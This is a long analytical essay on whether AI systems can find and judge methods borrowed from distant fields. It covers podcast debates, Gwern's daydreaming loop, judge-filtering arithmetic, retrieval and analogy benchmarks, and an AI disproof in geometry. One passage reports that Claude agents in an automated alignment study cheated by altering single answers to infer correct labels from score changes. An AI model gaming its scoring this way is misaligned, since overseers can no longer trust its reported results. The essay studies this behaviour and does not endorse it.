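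If broad reading were enough, models that had read widely should have started making discoveries. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, released on 8 August 2023. Patel said that models had more or less memorized all of human knowledge but hadn't managed to "make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that a known drug might cure another disease.

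Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't really have an answer, but he thought that models already knew more than people and were not yet skilled enough to put that knowledge together. He expected biology to suit them because discoveries there depend more on knowing many facts than in physics, and he said that models were "just on the cusp".

The economist Alex Tabarrok joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked them for any. When he reposted the question on Marginal Revolution in February 2025, he was less sure and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

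Patel asked again in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 episode with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, this time using the example of magnesium and migraine. (Patel said that supplements had cured many migraines, which is more than the trials show.) Alexander replied that people can't make such connections either. English speakers know "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any realize that the words share an old root meaning luck until they read it in an etymology dictionary, and then it seems obvious. This is the same gap between noticing a connection and judging it that psychologists found with the radiation problem, and here too everyone already has the knowledge.

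Patel offered the archaeologist David Anthony as a counterexample. Anthony noticed that languages across India and Europe have related words for things like wheels and carts, and inferred that the languages descend from that of one group of people. Genetic evidence later supported this. Alexander replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthony had thought about the subject for years and had good instincts about which comparisons to try. He said a model that compared everything with everything would have too many combinations to work through.

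Kokotajlo thought that nobody had seriously tried to get connections out of models, for instance by building software that prompts them to look. Larger models might also notice more. His main point was about training: predicting text does little to reward a model for linking distant facts, so there was no reason to expect it to be good at that. (Gwern Branwen's reply, *LLM Daydreaming*, was that models should keep testing random pairs of ideas in the background.)

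Apart from Tabarrok's joke, all of these replies concede that reading is not enough by itself. They attribute the problem to a lack of skill, search or training, and developers can work on each of those.

By the summer of 2026 Patel's complaint was out of date. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Sanderson on 30 June, he said that an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry was the kind of connection he had been asking for, and admitted that he was now "totally moving the goalpost". Sanderson still found it odd that such a connection had taken so long. He wondered whether the cause was that models write by repeatedly predicting what comes next, since a jump to a distant field is almost by definition an unlikely continuation. Patel put more weight on training data. If developers train a model on problems that require two fields at once, they reward it for making the jump.

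In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote that AI systems were now matching ideas across mathematics on a huge scale and had produced hundreds of important results. He expects AI research to go the same way, since it also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. He thinks AI may equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from 24 November, however, he describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job.

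So the objection no longer works as a claim about what models can never do, but it still counts against the simplest version of the breadth view. Models had already read an enormous amount in 2023, and their improvement over the next three years probably didn't come mainly from reading more. On a more careful version of the view, breadth is enough once a model can reason well. Supporters of the recognition view can reply that a model learns to reason about mathematics by working through a great many problems, which is a form of practice. Mathematics is unusual because a proof is itself a piece of text and either works or doesn't, so the model can practise on the real thing. Reading papers about neural networks, by contrast, gives a model no practice on the networks themselves, and it is often hard to tell whether an explanation of a network is right.

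Some supporters of broad AI think that training on text will not be enough. In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) agrees with the breadth view that specialization hides patterns that run across the sciences. But she wants to train models on measurements and simulations as well as papers, and reports that models of fluid flow do better in aerodynamics or astrophysics after training on data about oceans or biological fluids. The nearest equivalent for interpretability would be a model trained on other networks' activations as well as what researchers have written about them.

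## The view that cheap trial can replace recognition

On the trial view, a system can pair methods with problems almost blindly, as long as experiments are cheap and their results are clear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report on AI agents that did safety research, suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for a lack of research taste. The recognition and breadth views, by contrast, both assume that someone has to see that a method fits a problem before using it.

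### Gwern's daydreaming loop

*LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen's reply to Patel, describes a system of this kind. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. Have a language model look for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis.
3. Have a critic, which can be the same model with a different prompt, score the link from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
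4. If the link scores well, add it to the store, where later draws can combine it with something else.

The last step lets the loop reach ideas with three or more parts by joining two of them first. It will miss an idea if every smaller combination of its parts looks dull, but Branwen suspects such ideas are too rare to matter.

The loop works only if judging a link is easier than producing one. Branwen calls this difference a generator-verifier gap and gives the example of puns, which are easier to laugh at than to make up. He also worries that a system that searches for links its own critic rates highly may end up accepting bad ones, and wonders whether it would need an outside check before saving anything.

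The loop is expensive because nearly all random pairs are useless. Branwen roughly estimates that this "daydreaming tax" is at most 20 times the ordinary cost of using a model. He bases the estimate on a comparison with human thought rather than a measured success rate, so it gives little idea of what one good discovery would cost. Pairing only related topics would save money, but the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones.

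A system used only to find methods for interpretability can at least fix one side of each pair. Suppose there are 100 open problems in interpretability and 10,000 methods from other fields, which makes a million pairs. If generating and criticizing a link costs ten cents, covering every pair costs $100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Running a $300 experiment on every pair would cost $300 million, so the critic has to cut the list down first.

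### The arithmetic of filtering

Take 1,000 candidate imports, of which 10 are apt, meaning that the method really does fit the problem. A judge accepts 80% of the apt candidates and 10% of the others. It passes 8 apt candidates and 99 inapt ones, so only 7.5% of what it passes is apt. In general, if a share p of the candidates is apt, and the judge accepts a fraction s of the apt ones and f of the rest, then

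share of accepted candidates that are apt = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

| Apt candidates accepted | Inapt candidates accepted | What the judge passes | Share apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 apt, 99 inapt | 7.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 apt, 99 inapt | 9.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 apt, about 10 inapt | 45% |

A judge that never misses an apt candidate is hardly better than the original. Cutting false acceptances to 1% helps much more, because inapt candidates far outnumber apt ones. Adding a second judge with the original error rates would also help, raising the share to 39%, but only if the two judges' mistakes were independent. Two language models that have read the same papers will probably accept many of the same inapt analogies.

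Even the original judge is quite good. If its scores for apt and inapt candidates follow bell curves of equal width, it would rank a random apt candidate above a random inapt one about 93% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. On the same bell-curve assumption, a judge that ranked 60% of pairs correctly and still accepted 80% of apt candidates would also accept 69% of inapt ones. This would raise the share of apt candidates only from 1% to 1.2%.

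That comparison is too harsh on the critic. The proposals in the study were all reasonably sensible, while random pairings include a lot of nonsense that any judge would reject. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. But a critic is probably much better at removing nonsense than at choosing among plausible candidates.

How much this matters depends on the next step. Suppose that judging is free and that a decisive test can establish whether an import works. These are the costs of each success:

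| Judge | Tests per success | If a test costs $1 | If a test takes four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $100 | Nearly 8 years |
| Accepts 10% of inapt candidates | 13 | $13 | About a year |
| Accepts 1% of inapt candidates | 2.2 | $2.20 | 9 weeks |

If a decisive test costs one dollar, a system can try every candidate without a judge, and it will also find the two apt candidates the judge would have rejected. If the test takes four weeks, the system needs a good judge to choose what to test. The more expensive or slower a decisive test is, the more judgment the system needs. Without a decisive test, the system has no way to pick out the eight good candidates among the 107.

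### Proofs and explanations

Mathematics comes closest to the one-dollar test. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. It can accept or reject a proof that uses a technique from a distant field without any information about why the technique suits the problem.

Finding a proof can still be expensive, and a perfect test is not much use if a system never proposes anything that passes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. An early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other models settled none, so a success cost about $10,000. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. It settled two of those in only one of three tries each, which suggests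 that repeated trial helps. But 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed, and the total cost was more than $220,000.

A proof checker also only establishes that the statement in front of it is true, which may not be the statement anybody cared about. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent's own verifier, which works in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these as right or wrong:

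- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading or a faulty version of the problem.
- 13 answered the question that Erdős meant, and for 8 of those the literature already had a solution.

So 6.5% of the graded answers were what the researchers wanted, close to the 7.5% in the invented example. Lean would not have caught the 50 misdirected answers if the formal statements had contained the same mistakes. *OEIS Open* (2026), another set of open conjectures for testing models, makes the related point that wrongly formalized conjectures are probably easier to settle than correct ones, so a system that tries everything will tend to settle the faulty ones first.

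A method borrowed into interpretability usually produces a plausible explanation, such as a list of directions in a model's activations with a label for each, and researchers have no agreed way to check it as Lean checks a proof. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the standard scores for sparse autoencoders, which are proxies because nobody knows a language model's true features. At some settings, two of the scores got worse the longer a sparse autoencoder trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants from three random starting points each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and on several measures a different variant scored best for each starting point. A system that tried a thousand variants and kept those with the best scores on measures like these would mostly be selecting for luck.

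### Can a computer verify progress in interpretability?

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that low-effort trials can replace recognition. It proposes grading an explanation by what somebody can do with it. For example, a prompt may contain ten worked examples, and a researcher may want to measure how much each contributed to the model's answer. Computing the exact Shapley values gives a definite result but is slow, because it requires running the model on all 1,024 subsets of the examples. A good explanation of the model's internals should make it possible to find the same values faster.

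The proposed procedure goes as follows:

1. A research agent develops an interpretability method without seeing the tasks that will grade it.
2. The method processes the target model once and stores a description of it.
3. A second agent, which stays fixed, attempts the hidden tasks with and without the description.
4. The method's reward depends on how much the description improves the second agent's results and how much computation it saves.

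Written out, the reward for a method I is

R(I) = average over hidden tasks t of R_t(P₁ − P₀, C₀ − C₁)

where P is performance, C is computation, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the description. The post's author thinks about 25 tasks might be enough. They must have answers that a computer can check, because a system that optimizes against an AI judge may simply learn the judge's biases. If the scheme works, nobody needs to recognize whether a borrowed method fits. They can just run it and look at the reward.

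Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a similar small test in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used up to four of ten listed attributes. Another model was given ten of these decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the trained models gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. So a test of this kind can show which tools are useful, at least when researchers have chosen the hidden rules themselves.

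Zhong and colleagues then let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a better tool. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600, or less than $8 each. The best one beat the strongest existing tool by 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and the search found no new kind of signal. This is only weak evidence against the view that cheap trial can replace recognition. If each try had an independent 1% chance of a breakthrough, there would be a 46% chance that all 78 failed. The tries also mostly recombined familiar interpretability tools instead of borrowing methods from distant fields.

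A more basic objection to the forum post is that the winning method might not explain anything. A commenter on *Prospects for Alignment Automation* pointed out that the stored description need not be readable, so the scheme might automate research into something other than interpretability. The author agreed that the result might not count as interpretability in the current sense. If the optimization succeeds, the author gives only a 40% chance to outcomes that identify general structure inside networks, 25% to a collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight, and 15% to methods that win without using the internals. A second commenter thought it might be possible to automate checks of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation, but that a better score might not mean better human understanding.

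The tasks also cover only checkable behaviour, and the author doubts that a method developed on short inputs would reveal a model's long-term plans. Validity conditions are again the problem, since a borrowed method could pass all 25 tasks if its assumptions happen to hold in them and then fail elsewhere, as the option-pricing formula did after the 1987 crash.

### Whether the critic is recognition under another name

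Supporters of the recognition view can accept the arithmetic and reply that the loop still depends on recognition. The critic has to judge structural fit to accept most of the apt imports and only 1% of the others.

This reply is right about judging candidates when tests are hard to run, but it leaves out noticing them. The psychology experiments suggest that people find noticing harder than judging, and the loop replaces noticing with a long list of candidates. The reply also fails where a decisive test is easy to run, since Lean's checker can verify a proof without assessing structural fit. Designing the test still takes some judgment, as the 50 misdirected Erdős answers show, but people can design a test once and use it on thousands of candidates.

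Anthropic's report shows how far trial can go when a system has a score to aim at. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on code (0.47), but it gave no significant improvement on a production-scale model. The agents also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose to work out the correct label.

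These agents weren't pairing ideas blindly, however. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same project, say that generating a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. They also argue against keeping or dropping ideas by score alone. An agent that reads the training logs may find that a run failed because of a bad setting, fix it, and get a good result. The same would apply to borrowing, where a failed test may mean that somebody adapted the method badly and not that it doesn't fit. (These lessons come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.)

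The trial-based approach that succeeded involved learning from each experiment, which is close to what the recognition view recommends. But if agents can learn enough in five days at $22 per agent-hour, the resulting judgment hardly seems scarce, at least on problems where results can be scored reliably.

The agents were less good at exploring a wide range of ideas, and soon settled on similar ones unless they had different starting points. In a later Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique. Branwen's random draws would at least force such agents to consider distant methods. For interpretability, though, the agents would usually still need a critic good enough to make up for the lack of a test.

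## Tests of whether language models notice and judge distant matches

An AI system that borrows methods for interpretability has to think of candidates and then reject those that don't fit. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly with problems from the natural sciences. Models do well at picking a useful distant paper from a list. When they have to think of a source themselves, they keep suggesting the same few, although a change to the prompt helps a good deal.

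### Choosing from a list

Jung and colleagues released the Cross-Pollination Retrieval benchmark in October 2026. Each of its 1,300 queries states a research problem in about 20 words. The task is to rank 151 papers so that the one useful paper, which is on a different topic, comes near the top.

The pairs come from borrowings that scientists had already made:

1. The researchers took papers from 2010 to 2025 in leading venues across 26 fields and listed the works they cite on other topics.
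2. A language model looked for an analogy between each paper and the work it cites. It threw out about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citation was only background. A second model checked that the paper really used the cited work's contribution.
3. A model wrote the query from the paper's problem, leaving out the solution and the vocabulary of the source field.
4. A model rated from 0 to 3 how well the cited work could solve the problem as stated. Pairs that scored below 2 dropped out.
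5. The other 150 candidates are papers that look relevant but that a model rated 0 or 1.

In one pair, the problem is to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. The useful paper is about extending a partial colouring of a graph. Other pairs are closer in subject, such as a study of gene sequences in cotton flowers and the study of tilapia, a fish, that it borrowed from. About 80% of the pairs cross between fields, and 45% cross between the four broadest divisions of science.

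| Method | Useful paper ranked first | Useful paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1% | 7% |
| SPECTER2, trained on scientific citations | 2% | 9% |
| Best of eleven retrievers | 12% | 26% |
| Language model | 58% | 81% |

Retrievers are programs fast enough to search millions of papers. Most convert each text separately into numbers and compare the numbers, while the simplest compare words. The language model in the last row, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, instead reads the problem and the candidates together. It narrows the list to ten in a tournament, then scores those ten. People show a similar gap between recalling structural matches and judging them.

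The 81% is probably too high for real borrowing, because language models also decided what went into the test. Step 4 removed a scientist's borrowing if a model that was given only the query and the paper judged that it made no sense. Step 5 kept an unhelpful paper out of the candidates if a model wrongly rated it as useful. The test therefore leaves out many of the cases that a language model would get wrong. OpenAI's models produced the labels and Xiaomi's produced the ranking, but models trained on much the same text will share some mistakes. A human annotator agreed closely with the labels (Cohen's κ of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so most of them are probably sound, although a person who reads the same abstract may miss the same connections.

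Memory may also have improved the results, because a 2026 model was probably trained on many of these papers, including their reference lists. Only a test restricted to knowledge from before each paper was published could rule this out.

Taken at face value, though, the model is a good critic when the list contains a useful paper, as every list in this test did. Its top ten candidates include 81% of the useful papers and 6% of the others, which is slightly better than the first imaginary judge in the arithmetic of filtering. Its first choices include 58% of the useful papers and 0.3% of the others, so more than half of them are useful. The model never had to decide that nothing fitted, which a system that pairs methods with problems at random would have to do nearly every time.

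An earlier benchmark, *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), did more to guard against memory by using 1,386 papers from 2024 onwards, in 12 disciplines. A language model extracted each paper's research question and the two or three earlier works that had inspired its hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked the extractions for 62 papers and found major errors in about 8%. The models being tested then looked for the earlier works among 75 candidates, cutting the list first to 15 and then to three. GPT-4o kept 83% of the true inspirations after the first cut and 46% of them after the second, compared with 4% expected by chance.

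These models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Jung and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't require an inspiration to come from another field, so it isn't specifically a test of distant matches. Neither are ScholarCatalyst and MUSES, two similar benchmarks from 2026. Still, in a sample of 100 failures, 56% happened because the model relied on overlap with the title or abstract, and another 23% because it missed a helpful paper from another discipline that used different terms.

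Models also produced incomplete hypotheses when they were given the right papers. Liu and colleagues gave models the papers that had inspired a published hypothesis and asked them to write one. The models scored between 43 and 57 out of 100 for how well they covered the key points of the published hypothesis. The most common fault was leaving out something important from the papers provided.

### Describing a paper by what it computes

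If different vocabulary hides a match, removing the vocabulary should expose it. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, tested this on 109 papers from 18 families of methods, each with one mathematical core that different fields use under different names. For example, the same calculation on a network of links can rank web pages, scientific journals and sports teams.

Claude Haiku, a language model, described what each paper computes without naming the field or any standard method. Instead of "PageRank", it had to write something like "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph". A simple word-based search then compared the descriptions. Out of 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, 210 were true matches.

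Kulikowski measured average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one and about 0.04 if the order is random. Searching the original abstracts gave 0.222, and searching the new descriptions gave 0.513. Four retrievers that specialize in scientific papers did worse on the abstracts than the plain word search, probably because they had learned to group papers by topic or citation.

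Most of the gain came from describing the calculation, which abstracts often fail to do, rather than from removing the field's vocabulary. In a comparison using a smaller model to write the descriptions, average precision rose from 0.222 to 0.314 when the descriptions kept the field's vocabulary, and to 0.352 when they dropped it. The increase from 0.314 to 0.352 could be due to chance.

Another experiment checked that the descriptions really follow the calculation. A different model rewrote ten papers in two ways, once moving the paper to a new field but keeping the calculation, and once keeping the field but changing the calculation. These are the similarities to the original, where 1 means identical:

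| What the search compares | New field, same calculation | Same field, new calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the calculation | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Abstract | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The descriptions play the same role as Catrambone and Holyoak's rewording of the radiation problem, but the cheap language model that wrote them was not told which papers matched. It also ran no experiments, which counts against the idea that only hands-on work can supply a relational description. However, each paper already explained its mathematics. Nobody has written such an explanation for most of what happens inside a neural network, so an interpretability researcher may have no explanation of the target problem to give the method.

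Matches were also harder to find when nobody had planted them. Kulikowski searched a collection of 501 papers and set aside the known families. Three language models judged 8 of the top 30 pairs to be genuine candidates for borrowing, compared with none of 30 random pairs. They found no genuine candidates below 20th place. Some of the eight pairs linked closely related methods, such as two for tracking the orientation of a moving object. But a few borrowings worked when Kulikowski tried them. In one, an open-source statistical solver reproduced the output of specialized software for calculating antibiotic doses.

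### Thinking of a source without a list

One of Jung and colleagues' side experiments comes closer to a researcher's usual situation, in which nobody supplies a list. GLM-5.3, another language model, wrote an imaginary document that would answer the query, without seeing any candidates. The researchers then used a word search to find papers that resembled it. This put the useful paper in the top ten 44% of the time, compared with 16% for a word search on the query alone, so the model could often describe roughly the right kind of source. The difference between 44% and 81% doesn't measure how much harder noticing is, because a word search will miss a good idea that the model expressed in other words.

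Shen and colleagues tested noticing more directly in May 2026. They took 50 biomedical problems from published papers and asked three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) for solutions in one of three ways:

- An ordinary prompt asked for a solution.
- A cross-field prompt had the model name other fields and look for solutions there.
- An analogy prompt had the model list the objects and relations in the problem, find a problem in another field with some of the same relations, and only then look for a solution. (This follows structure-mapping theory.)

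Each method produced 150 solutions per problem. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. With the ordinary prompt, the 150 answers amounted to fewer than three different fields and about six different solutions. The cross-field prompt, which told the model to look in other fields, did little better, with fewer than three fields and about eight solutions. The analogy prompt produced roughly twice the variety of the cross-field prompt, with nearly six fields and 16 solutions.

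It also produced more ideas that were new to the problem. A language model searched the literature for earlier uses of each solution, and these are the percentages it judged novel:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cross-field prompt | Analogy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 38% | 69% |

An idea can be new because nobody has thought of it or because it is bad. Four biomedical AI researchers compared pairs of solutions and found the analogy-based one more novel 78% of the time. But they considered only 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of those from the cross-field prompt, and they often disagreed about which solutions were reasonable. The method costs about two cents per problem, so accepting somewhat lower quality for more variety may be worthwhile if somebody can afford to test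 the results.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Shen and colleagues picked one promising solution for each of four problems, and Claude Code wrote most of the software.

| Problem | Analogy | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers respond differently to the same economic policy | Finite mixture model, which treats a population as several groups | Combined with an existing method, cut the error in the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 |
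| Inferring which cells signal to each other | A radio receiver separates a signal from noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat 14 published methods on one of two measures |
| Measuring how the two halves of a mouse's brain interact | Traffic flows through a communication network | PCMCI, which looks for causes in data over time | Correlated 0.73 with the published method's results and predicted behaviour about as well |
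| Predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material | A chess piece is worth more on some squares than others | Tables of value by position | Beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons and set records on 2 of 6 datasets |

A language model can find a method in another field that works, but the borrowed method may still have to be combined with an existing one. Used alone, the mixture model captured the spread of responses quite well but predicted the average change in gene activity poorly, scoring 0.08 on a measure where the existing method scored 0.47. Combining the two methods kept most of the strengths of both.

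These four successes were chosen, so they can't show how often the approach works. The researchers also compared them with published methods, not with solutions from the ordinary prompt, which might have done equally well. Some of the borrowing was not very distant either. Biologists already use mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios, even if they hadn't applied them to these exact problems.

The models also had help describing the target. The prompt for the first problem explained that existing methods learn only the average response and miss the differences between cells. From that diagnosis, it is a fairly short step to a method for populations made up of different groups. A supporter of the recognition view could reasonably say that the biologists who made the diagnosis had done the hard part. The cases therefore show that models can find a source for a well-described problem, but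 not that they can work out which relations matter in a system nobody understands yet.

### What people and models carry over

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) used a product-design task to compare what people and seven language models take from a source once they are given one. Some participants got a product, such as a backpack, and a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus. They had to name a property of the source and turn it into a new feature of the product. Others got only the product and had to meet a need that its users might have. The 140 people who took part were recruited online. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and about 900 other people then rated them.

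For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people tended to suggest thorns to deter thieves, while models suggested tiny spines that collect drinking water from the air. For a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that would seal scratches. The models' ideas clustered near the top of a scale from 1 (copying a surface feature) to 5 (copying a mechanism or way of organizing something), and people's ideas clustered near the bottom.

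The study's first author coded all 1,400 of these ideas alone, so it is unclear whether another person would have scored them the same way. An indirect check, which measured how strongly the wording evoked the senses and bodily movement, showed a very small difference in the same direction (3.11 for people and 3.07 for models). The basic contrast is probably real, because the examples are so striking. However, the instructions allowed participants to copy any property, so a thorny backpack was a good answer. Engineers with a problem to solve would have had more reason to think about mechanisms.

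Because the experimenters supplied the sources at random, the task didn't test whether participants could notice a match or reject a bad one. But it is relevant to Branwen's proposal to feed models random pairs of ideas. A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5, but gave models no overall benefit. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did benefit when the source was far enough from the product, by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 for the most distant tenth. So random sources may help a strong model slightly if they are distant. Across all the ideas, the more original ones tended to be much less feasible (r = −0.74).

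### Whether training data or reasoning is the bottleneck

In *ResearchBench*, Liu and colleagues argue that training data, rather than reasoning, limits models' ability to find inspirations. Text often discusses two ideas from the same field but rarely connects ideas from distant fields, so a model that learns from it will form strong links within fields and weak ones between them.

Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Scores rose from 12% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 38% for one with 8 billion, then levelled off, with all the stronger models between 40% and 46%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash (40% and 41%). But the scores may also have levelled off because several of the 75 candidates could have inspired a good hypothesis, and the benchmark counts only the ones the scientists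 used. Nobody tested whether changing the training data would change the scores.

Two later studies did train models on examples of successful matches. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2026), in *TCA-SIR*, took Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier benchmark, and trained it to write down what principle a candidate paper offers for a particular target problem and then score the paper. On 240 papers kept out of training, these are the percentages of true inspirations that different versions placed in the top three of 75:

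| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | True inspirations in the top three |
|---|---|
| Untrained, states each paper's principle without regard to the target | 19% |
| Untrained, states the principle that could help the target | 22% |
| Untrained, chooses directly | 37% |
| Trained to score only | 44% |
| Trained to state the principle and score | 48% |

Asking the untrained model to reason about principles made it perform worse. It tended to give vague answers, such as "functionalized carbon materials" for a battery, whereas the trained model identified the chemical groups that trap an unwanted by-product. Training helped whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning, and the extra benefit of writing it out could be due to chance. The same 8-billion-parameter model produced all the training labels from the known answers, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model.

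Jung and colleagues got a larger effect by training retrievers on 10,573 pairs like those in their benchmark. Training raised the rate at which a 4-billion-parameter retriever placed the useful paper in the top ten from 17% to 69%. Training on the same amount of ordinary search or citation data helped little.

Training data clearly matters, but probably not because it supplies particular links between fields, as the original claim suggests. When the researchers removed all the queries and useful papers in one broad division of science, such as the health sciences, from the training data, the retriever still improved on that division by 38 to 54 percentage points. If models lacked only particular links, training on other fields should have helped little. The retriever seems to have learned something general about what makes a paper useful for a distant problem, so its earlier weakness could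 be described as a missing skill just as well as a gap in the data.

The prompting experiments point the same way. Shen's analogy prompt and Kulikowski's descriptions both gave much better results without any further training. The models must already have had the necessary knowledge, and a different procedure brought it out. (The untrained Llama did worse with a similar procedure, perhaps because it is a much weaker model than the ones Shen and colleagues used.)

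Other studies suggest that the ability to use a relation is separate from knowing the facts. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only cases where a model could name both authors when asked directly, and the models still failed on many of them. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere changed the answer in some of these failures. Altering the model's activations while it processed the analogy corrected up to 38% of the remaining failures, so in those cases the model had the information but had not applied it.

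Larger models seem to benefit more from examples in another domain. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave worked examples from a set of formal proofs to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, then tested the models on a different kind of logic puzzle. The examples raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for the smallest model, 5.3 for the middle one and 12.3 for the largest. Larger models often train on more text as well, so this test can't fully separate the effects of reasoning and data either.

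On balance, the results favour the more careful version of the breadth view, that wide reading is enough once a model has the skill to use it. A model can gain some of that skill by practising matching papers, without experiments on the systems they describe. This would help interpretability, a young field with few past borrowings to train on, if the gains carry over to it as they did to the divisions of science that Jung and colleagues held out.

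## What AI proofs show about borrowing between fields of mathematics

Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find matches that scientists have already made. When a model solves an open problem with tools from another field, it can't simply have reproduced a known match. In the best-documented case, announced by OpenAI (2026) on 20 May, one of the company's unreleased models used algebraic number theory to disprove a famous conjecture in geometry. Nine mathematicians then commented on the proof, and several discussed why people had missed it.

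### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in the plane. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal steps also have length 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives two examples. If the grid spacing is 1/5, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². If the spacing is 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7².

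To see why 65 works so well, treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The squared distance from 0 to a + bi is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi). Among the Gaussian integers, the primes 5 and 13 each split into a mirror-image pair:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at squared distance 65 from 0. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and rotating each product by quarter turns gives 16 points in all. Including another prime that splits, such as 17, would double the number to 32, but it would also make the steps longer, so the grid would have to be larger.

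With the best balance, Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this is also true of the best possible arrangement. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is n^(4/3).

### Letting the number field grow

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding something like i to the fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field of numbers a + bi has degree 2. Adding √3 raises the degree to 4, since a typical number is then a + bi + c√3 + di√3. The numbers of this form with whole-number coefficients make a regular grid in four dimensions. Projecting a finite block of that grid onto the plane gives a more complicated set of points than Erdős's.

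Primes can split into more factors in a larger field, which creates more steps of the same length. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), gives a rough count of how much this helps:

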